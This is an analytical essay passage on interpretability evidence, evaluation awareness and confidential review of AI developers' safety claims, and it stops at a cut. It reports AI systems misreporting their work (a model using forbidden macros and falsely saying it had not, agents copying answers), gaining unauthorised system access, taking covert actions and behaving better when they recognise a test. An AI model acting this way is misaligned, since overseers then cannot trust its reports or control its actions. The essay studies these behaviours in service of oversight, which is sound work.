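Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that edits to real models can mislead researchers in this way. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu use that result in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) to argue that papers should state the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a good test score as a substitute.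 They chose the papers by hand, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one.

### From one model to another

An explanation that is right about one model can also be wrong about another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Components in two models might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components, or correspond to similar patterns in the weights. Evidence for one kind of similarity doesn't establish the others.

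Trott tested two of these with attention heads that look at the previous token, which induction heads rely on. The test used Pythia, a family of small open models, in four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions trained on the same data with different random seeds. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variation in that attention over training. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes.

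A claim about when these attention heads form may therefore hold for a similar model, but a claim that a particular head performs the function may fail even in a model trained on the same data. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to, and that isn't enough to establish what they do.

MechEvalAgent's test of generality is much weaker than Trott's. A finding passes on a new model if the checker can verify it with at least one example, and the checker has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input. If a false finding had a 30 per cent chance of seeming to hold on each attempt, it would pass 66 per cent of the time.

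### Replicating a claim without the paper

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems only the claim to be tested from each of 16 recent interpretability papers. The systems had to design and run their own experiments without seeing the paper or its code. Wang and colleagues call this reproduction, but by the National Academies' definition it is closer to replication.

Mechanist uses separate AI agents to propose, run and verify experiments, and has a library of 32 interpretability methods. Three human experts gave it 87.2 per cent for use of data, 83.3 for experimental design, 92.2 for execution and 86.5 for analysis. These scores were about 9 to 13 per cent higher than Claude Code's, and 31 to 38 per cent higher than those of AI Scientist, an earlier system that often ran out of attempts while dealing with missing software and misplaced files.

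The scores measure how well each system tested the 16 claims, not how many of the claims held up. They also depend on the judge. Two AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues suspect that the human experts were better at noticing subtle errors of method. On the safety topic, the human experts gave even Mechanist only 67.4 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for Claude Code.

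AI replicators may also know the answer already, which makes their agreement with a famous paper weaker confirmation than it looks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits that people had already analysed. Claude could list the components of one circuit and their exact positions from memory, but it didn't mention recognising the circuit during the analysis. It was also using the evidence, since its accuracy fell when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results.

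Agreement with a published paper is also the wrong standard if the paper is mistaken. An earlier study had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. Scoring the agent on whether it matched the published label would have penalised it for noticing the discrepancy.

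*ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests agents on astrophysics papers, found early cases of agents making up answers. When the researchers did not hide a paper's key numbers, some agents copied them and raised their scores by 15 to 20 per cent or more. Hiding the numbers and improving the instructions stopped the visible cheating.

### Cheaper checks and more papers

AI agents are making replication cheaper, and running a replication now costs much less than having an expert decide whether it was a fair test. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to recreate figures from published papers after the originals had been removed. Faraday directs a larger coding model, and each attempt gets an hour and one-seventh of a graphics card. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent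 of machine learning tasks and 60 per cent of tasks from other sciences. However, an AI judge gave those scores, using marking schemes written by another AI. To check the judge, Falck and colleagues paid researchers £150 for each small set of attempts they ranked.

The same agents make papers easier to produce. Submissions to NeurIPS had already grown from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Bai and colleagues. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and checks 50 of them. If agents let it publish four times as many papers and check ten times as many, the share checked rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent, but the number of unchecked papers rises too, from 950 to 3,500. A reader who picks a paper at random is then more likely to get one that has been checked, but someone who has to review everything relevant to a safety claim may be worse off, because there is far more unchecked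 work to sort through.

One of Mechanist's new findings is that a "student" model gave unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of laboratory safety questions after training on text from an unsafe "teacher" model, up from 20.3 per cent before, although a filter had passed all of that text as safe. The main text identifies the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B, but the appendix identifies it as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The standard form of this experiment requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so anyone trying to replicate the finding needs to know which is correct.

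### Who gets credit for checking

Researchers build careers on new findings, and Lan and colleagues point out that "cleaning work" earns little prestige. A successful replication may seem too dull to publish, and when one fails, it can take weeks to work out whether the replicator made a mistake. Google DeepMind had little to lose by announcing disappointing results from its autoencoders, but a student who needs a first paper has more reason to drop a failed project quietly.

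A few journals accept reproductions or negative results, and a group called Second Look Research produces open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety work. BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, has made 77 quick grants totaling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing, including computing for replications. Grants of that size cover running an experiment but not a researcher's salary.

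Lan and colleagues' platform would offer credit instead of money. Each user would have a public record of reviews, replications, negative results and small corrections, like the record programmers have of their contributions to shared code. The record would help a researcher's career only if employers and universities took such records seriously, and they have little reason to until many good researchers have one.

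Bai and colleagues suggest that in peer review, agents run the code while people judge a paper's originality and importance. If conferences did this before accepting papers, authors would have to fix missing files and unexplained numbers themselves, and fewer checks would depend on volunteers. Authors would also learn what the agents look for, and might tidy their code to satisfy them without testing their explanations more rigorously.

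## What outsiders can conclude from evidence inside a closed model

Most of the checks described so far used models that anyone can download. AI companies also cite internal evidence about models that outsiders can't examine, sometimes in their safety claims.

One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test, which anyone with the transcript can see. In unverbalised evaluation awareness, the model's activations represent the situation as a test but its text never mentions one.

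Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that, given the company's alignment assessment, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. If so, good test results are weaker support for the claim.

### The figures for Claude Mythos Preview

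In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing released with the model, Anthropic describes automated audits in which another AI model played out risky situations with Mythos Preview. The company removed transcripts where the scenario itself mentioned testing, then graded each of the model's turns for awareness that it was being evaluated. It found no awareness in 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and awareness in 7.6 per cent. In most of that last group, the model did not state this awareness.

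To detect unspoken awareness of being tested, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in English. The tool read the activations at the colon just before each reply, and an AI grader looked for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the tool's description included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

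The size of the result depends on the unit counted. Awareness of any kind appeared in 7.6 per cent of turns. Unspoken awareness appeared in about 29 per cent of conversations, which is the figure in *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card, and in more than half of full investigations, which can include several conversations. The percentage rises partly because larger units contain more turns. If 7.6 per cent of turns showed awareness independently of each other, 27 per cent of four-turn conversations and 51 per cent of nine-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. Some investigations also ended with a discussion that mentioned evaluation more openly.

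As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's use of Claude Code and found latent awareness of being tested in seven, or 0.3 per cent. The tool therefore doesn't flag every conversation as a test. But ordinary programming is very different from a request for uranium, and Anthropic acknowledged that false alarms might be more common in tense situations. It also tried a probe trained on prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test, but the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the English descriptions.

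Anthropic then tested whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour. It steered an earlier version of the model against three directions linked to being tested or watched. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception barely rose, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, this version misbehaved less than the ordinary Claude Opus 4.6. The standard audit scores were therefore somewhat too favourable, but the experiment revealed no severe hidden misalignment.

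### Natural language autoencoders

The English descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic used the method in the Mythos Preview card before publishing a full account in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed version is text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from a single token and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training reduces the average of

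‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original list of activations, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The team measures success as the share of variation explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of text written by Claude. They later paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

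Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found some.

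In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of individual features supported this.

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, generated from a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Researchers can catch such an error by reading the passage, but they can't check claims about a model's beliefs that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. These errors are a good reason to be wary of the subtitle of Anthropic's plain-language announcement, *Natural Language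 Autoencoders* (2026), which describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

Since the researchers couldn't observe Opus 4.6's beliefs about being tested, they changed conditions that should affect those beliefs and checked whether the measurement moved as expected. They sampled descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated a test. The three comparisons gave these results:

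- **Tests and ordinary use.** More than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary programming sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measurement on all six evaluations tried, and steering away from it lowered the measurement.
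- **Realistic prompts.** When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound like requests from real users, the measurement fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations.

These results are good evidence that the method can detect rises and falls in awareness, but they don't establish how much awareness there is. Under the 50-token rule, false alarms in 0.1 per cent of descriptions would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts, and false alarms in 1 per cent would flag about 40 per cent. The rule can also miss real cases. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the method detected it, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the measurement is best used to compare evaluations or conditions.

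Anthropic released the training code and trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open-weight models, with an interactive version on Neuronpedia. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* listed the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody outside Anthropic can build an NLA for Claude, because both halves start as copies of Claude's weights, which outsiders don't have.

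### Five premises

A reader of the Mythos Preview card might conclude that evaluation awareness isn't hiding severe misalignment in the model. This conclusion depends on five premises, and publication helps much more with some than with others.

| Premise | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The method works in general | The paper, code and trained tools for open models |
| It works on this model | Access to the model's activations, or detailed validation results for the model |
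| The developer ran it as described | The original code, transcripts and logs |
| The developer did not select the results | A record of every test, preferably with a plan written beforehand |
| The result bears on the safety claim | A clear account of the test and the claim |

Open publication is most useful for testing the claim that the method works in general. Outsiders can repeat the three comparisons on Gemma or Llama, try harder cases and look for conditions where the descriptions are misleading. As with the J-lens, success on an open model would make the method more credible but would not confirm any particular reading from Claude.

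The published tests are weaker evidence that the method works on Mythos Preview than they might seem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the three comparisons only on Opus 4.6, using random tokens from its replies. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read a single token before each reply. The control with programming sessions somewhat supports that version of the method, but the weak agreement with the probe counts against it.

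The choice of layer can also change what an NLA finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training. Agents with an NLA could find the cause of the model's odd habits without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. That NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs that read one two-thirds of the way through revealed some of the habits but not their connection to the reward model. Outsiders can discover this kind of weakness in an open model, but they can't tell whether Anthropic chose the right layer for Mythos Preview.

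Outsiders need records to check that a developer ran a test as described. Long documents often contain mistakes in description, and outsiders can see only some of them. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected figures that had the wrong model name and a wrong setting for one benchmark. Nobody outside the company could spot a similar mistake in, for example, the description of the filter that removed transcripts from the Mythos Preview audit.

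Even tests of outputs can be impossible to repeat. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found that outsiders can't independently reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compare with competitors'. These were ordinary benchmarks, which examine only a model's answers. Repeating a test of activations requires access to the activations as well as everything these benchmarks require.

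Selective reporting is the hardest problem to rule out from a published document. Anthropic had some reason to leave out the finding that Mythos Preview often recognises tests, since it makes the company's other results less reassuring. Its decision to publish the finding is evidence against a simple policy of hiding bad news. But a company can disclose a problem and still choose the most favourable way to measure or explain it. Simula's researchers thought Anthropic had done this with Mythos 5. The UK's AI safety institute had found that model about seven times more likely than older ones to compromise safety research tasks, and the researchers objected that Anthropic gave this result little prominence under a reassuring headline.

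The four examples of unspoken awareness in the Mythos Preview card were also selected. Anthropic disclosed that it chose cases that both the probe and the English descriptions flagged. These examples illustrate the phenomenon well but don't show how reliable the method is when its two tools disagree.

Outsiders can judge whether a result bears on the safety claim, and the Mythos Preview evidence has clear limits. Anthropic ran the steering experiment on an earlier version of the model. It also kept the steering weak, because stronger steering produced strange outputs, so some awareness may have remained. And the directions might miss a kind of awareness that the researchers' prompts didn't represent. Outsiders can raise these objections without access to Claude, as long as the system card describes what the company did in enough detail.

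In one case from training, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). The model used them anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Anyone with the transcript could see that the line was false. The NLA's output described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. That would be evidence of motive, but Anthropic said it had not tested whether reasoning about a grader caused the behaviour.

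### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

The main concern is laws and policies that ask for evidence that a model lacks hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same outputs as one that never had it. If it does, passing the test doesn't show whether the model has a hidden objective. In a comparison of seven laws and policies with the access that independent evaluators normally get, that access was never enough to support every claim.

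Evidence from inside the model could help, but an outsider gains less from it than the developer does. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would pass every output test. After a pass, the chance is still 10 per cent. Suppose the developer also has a probe that detects such an objective 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If the probe finds nothing, someone who ran it can lower the estimate to 0.6 per cent.

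An outsider also has to consider whether the developer would have reported a clean result whatever the probe found. If the outsider puts that possibility at 20 per cent, the chance of a hidden objective falls only to 2.6 per cent, and at 50 per cent it falls only to 5.5 per cent. The probe accuracy assumed here is illustrative, although Seth and Sankarapu cite linear probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses with 1 per cent false alarms. Publishing the probe's design helps outsiders estimate its accuracy, but it helps them much less in judging whether the developer would have reported a bad result.

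By Seth and Sankarapu's definition, the claim that Mythos Preview has unspoken evaluation awareness is fragile because outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The evidence is the right kind for this claim, since it comes from activations and is much stronger in audits than in ordinary use. The broader claim that this awareness hides no severe misalignment is fragile both because outsiders can't repeat the measurement and because the evidence is the wrong kind. Weak steering of an earlier version can reveal a problem, but finding none doesn't rule one out in the version Anthropic released.

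The definition of "fragile" covers every internal result from a closed model, because outsiders can't check any of them independently, so the label doesn't separate careful studies from careless ones. The requirement that evidence support the claim is more useful for telling them apart, and outsiders can apply it whenever a developer publishes enough detail. Seth and Sankarapu don't think interpretability is ready to verify these claims by itself. They want evaluators who already test models before release to be allowed to use probes and similar methods too.

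### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Developers are likely to rely more on internal evidence as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) cited Claude Mythos 5.2's system card in reporting that the model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both developments make even a complete transcript less informative to outsiders.

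Lindsey said that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as recent cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. The team still plans to do basic science.

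Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that some useful techniques need access to a model's internals, such as steering the model not to think it is being tested.

Outsiders can rerun a general method on an open model, but an investigation of one incident depends on a particular model, its logs and often its training data. For example, the explanation for Opus 4.6's Russian replies is convincing because the researchers found the faulty training examples, but only people inside Anthropic could search for them. Lindsey wants the public to get clear explanations of why models misbehave. Without the underlying records, readers can judge whether such an explanation makes sense but not whether it is correct. A confidential reviewer such as METR, an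 organisation that evaluates AI models, could check more of it.

### Whether internals should decide deployment

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against making evidence from a model's internals the deciding test for deployment. It accepts that such evidence can reveal failures that other tests miss. But it argues that the evidence isn't necessary when people can check a system's outputs independently, and isn't sufficient when nobody monitors the system or takes responsibility for it.

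Konrad and colleagues want authorities to approve an AI system for a particular use under rules similar to those for surgeons. Hospitals and regulators let a surgeon operate without a theory of her brain, relying on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw her licence. The proposed scheme for AI has six requirements: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, an accountable party, a way to appeal and a procedure for withdrawing approval. Strength in one can't make up for the absence of another.

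They also point out that knowing what a model represents doesn't guarantee control over what it does. In one clinical study they cite, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well its outputs reflected that information.

The argument is persuasive for a system that reads medical scans, because doctors can compare its answers with what later happens to patients. It is weaker when a model may have hidden objectives. Konrad and colleagues cite a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from an evaluation and one from real use, would pick out the evaluation about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model with that ability could behave well whenever it recognised an evaluation. They propose using several kinds of evaluator and continuing to monitor the model after release.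 But withdrawing approval after a failure helps only if the harm is limited or reversible.

If advocates of output testing are right, publishing interpretability research matters less for most deployment decisions than publishing the means to test outputs. They would publish the testing software, marking schemes and lists of known types of failure, while keeping sensitive test cases and private data confidential. A company that kept its interpretability methods secret could still qualify for deployment, as long as others could check its system in use. But it couldn't substitute a private reading of its model's activations for those checks.

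## Whether confidential review can replace publication

A developer that doesn't want to publish its evidence can show it to a trusted outsider, who then publishes a judgement. Anthropic gave two reasons for this approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some information relevant to safety could help malicious users, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

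Confidential review is the strongest alternative to open publication because it addresses whether the developer ran its tests as described and whether it left out bad results, which readers of a system card are least able to check. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its reviews give some idea of how well this works.

### METR's 2025 review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models as very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes substantially to a later catastrophe. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* the same day.

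Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions of the report, a draft of its internal review, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. If it had, the model might have learned to keep such reasoning out of its text, and an innocent-looking transcript would be weaker evidence that the model was aligned.

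Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR prompted the correction by asking a precise question, not by inspecting training records. A reader of the public report could have thought of the same question, but Anthropic would have had no obligation to answer it.

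An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it adds real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the main conclusion. The drop is only a rough measure of improvement, because some of the issues in the published version were new. Ten of those twelve issues concern the report's reasoning and two concern missing information, so a careful reader could have raised most of them without private access, although outsiders seldom spend two months on somebody else's risk report.

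METR also couldn't check some things. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but spoke to only one. It couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. A developer that set out to deceive a reviewer working mainly from documents and answers would have had a fair chance of succeeding.

Preparing evidence for a reviewer can expose mistakes before the reviewer reads any of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

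### Four tests for a redaction

Readers of a redacted report want to know whether the missing passages would change their minds. METR judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, and used the same criteria again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Question | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
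| Scope | What did Anthropic remove? | Short passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Do the stated reasons hold? | Yes | Yes, though METR would have worded one differently |
| Balance | Is the trade-off with transparency reasonable? | Yes | Yes, though part of one passage could have been public |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Only details of how the models compared with earlier ones affected its assessment | They had little influence on its conclusions |

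Materiality is the most useful of these to outsiders, who can learn from it whether the missing text contains a reason to doubt the rest. In 2025 METR also persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms what it had removed about the growth in computing power between models.

However, the tests apply only to passages that a company marks as removed. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal evaluations, monitoring and a staff survey, most of which readers never saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. A company can therefore avoid the tests by summarising its evidence instead of blacking it out.

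### Agreement with reservations

METR agreed in March 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it was "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

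Evidence from inside the model would matter most for this claim, and Anthropic's assessment did include interpretability work. But the private material that METR lists consists of documents and answers to more than two dozen questions, with no mention of access to activations. With that material, a reviewer can judge whether the company drew sensible conclusions from its measurements, but can't repeat the measurements.

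Some of Anthropic's private answers resolved METR's objections. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR had complained that the report didn't analyse why. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the complaint. Readers learn that the explanation satisfied METR, but they can't judge it themselves.

Other answers made METR more cautious. Anthropic told it that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in the report's other experiments. METR published both reactions, so in this case the public benefited from what Anthropic had disclosed privately.

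METR also drew on public evidence. It wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It also noticed a problem by comparing the risk report with the model's system card, which anyone could have done. According to the risk report, none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, five of them had first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

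Anthropic revised the report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from the review. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the earlier review because it describes the report as METR first received it. This was a sensible precaution, since someone who saw only the later review would underestimate how many problems the company's own staff had let through.

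METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research. It concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe (METR, 2026). Anthropic's summary of the staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which nobody could have seen from the summary alone. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and it agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's willingness to reject an argument while accepting its conclusion makes it more credible than a reviewer that always approves.

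### The November 2026 assessment

The most serious difficulty for confidential review comes from outside interpretability, in METR's 11-week investigation of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used performance data on released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

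METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents this conclusion without most of its support. METR could share its main judgements about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

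Anthropic's reason is also the main one for keeping some interpretability results private. If interpretability becomes as useful for building more capable AI as Soares expects, developers will have the same reason to redact the internal evidence behind their safety claims. As the methods improve, that evidence will become stronger, but the public may see less of it.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them. One careful reviewer is enough to catch a spreadsheet error, but additional readers are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, since one of them may know how to tell the interpretations apart.

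The same investigation also provides one of the best arguments for confidential review. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

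The public wording was accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure the company was. Only someone with both versions could point this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

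### Giving evaluators the activations

A reviewer who can only read documents can check much less than one who can run tests on the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, proposes giving outside evaluators a model's full written reasoning, its activations, permission to train it further, and versions with fewer safety restrictions.

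Under the proposal, outside evaluators should also get access equivalent to what a developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that those outside evaluators don't need it or could test the model equally well in another way. This would cover steering, so an outside evaluator could run its own version of Anthropic's steering experiment on Mythos Preview.

Apollo Research supports the proposal with an earlier experiment on OpenAI's o3. The model took covert actions in 13.2 per cent of cases, rising to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed its written reasoning about being tested. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The researchers needed permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary users don't have. They would need the model's activations to study awareness of testing that it never writes down.

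With this access, a reviewer could check whether an interpretability method works on the closed model itself. For example, the reviewer could take a probe that outsiders had already criticised and improved on Gemma or Qwen, train it on Claude's activations, and see whether the results support the company's interpretation. Apollo Research expects that isolated testing environments could protect trade secrets, but it leaves the technical details to future work. Apollo also tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the rule.

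Parity has its own weakness because it depends on what the developer chooses to do. A company that never steers its models during safety tests would have no steering tools to share. The minimum list, which includes activations, therefore matters at least as much as the parity rule.

### A review from public documents

Google DeepMind took a different approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a certain use. It argued that to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, a model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

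Six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, wrote *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The paper reports that they had little contact with the company beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end. They objected most strongly to the first step of the case, and looked for disasters that had happened without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

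The CrowdStrike case is the better of the two because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths, and Knight Capital's loss was below $1 billion. Both failures were accidents, and a model causing one deliberately would still have to make a harmful change look ordinary. That takes some stealth, though perhaps much less than the safety case assumes. The objection therefore weakens the claim about the most skilled people but does not show that stealth is unnecessary.

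The reviewers could raise it only because DeepMind had published its argument, and they want other developers to do the same. But they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to release Gemini, which tools and safeguards the case covered, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. A confidential reviewer could have settled these basic points with a few questions, as METR did with its checklist.

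### Who chooses the reviewer

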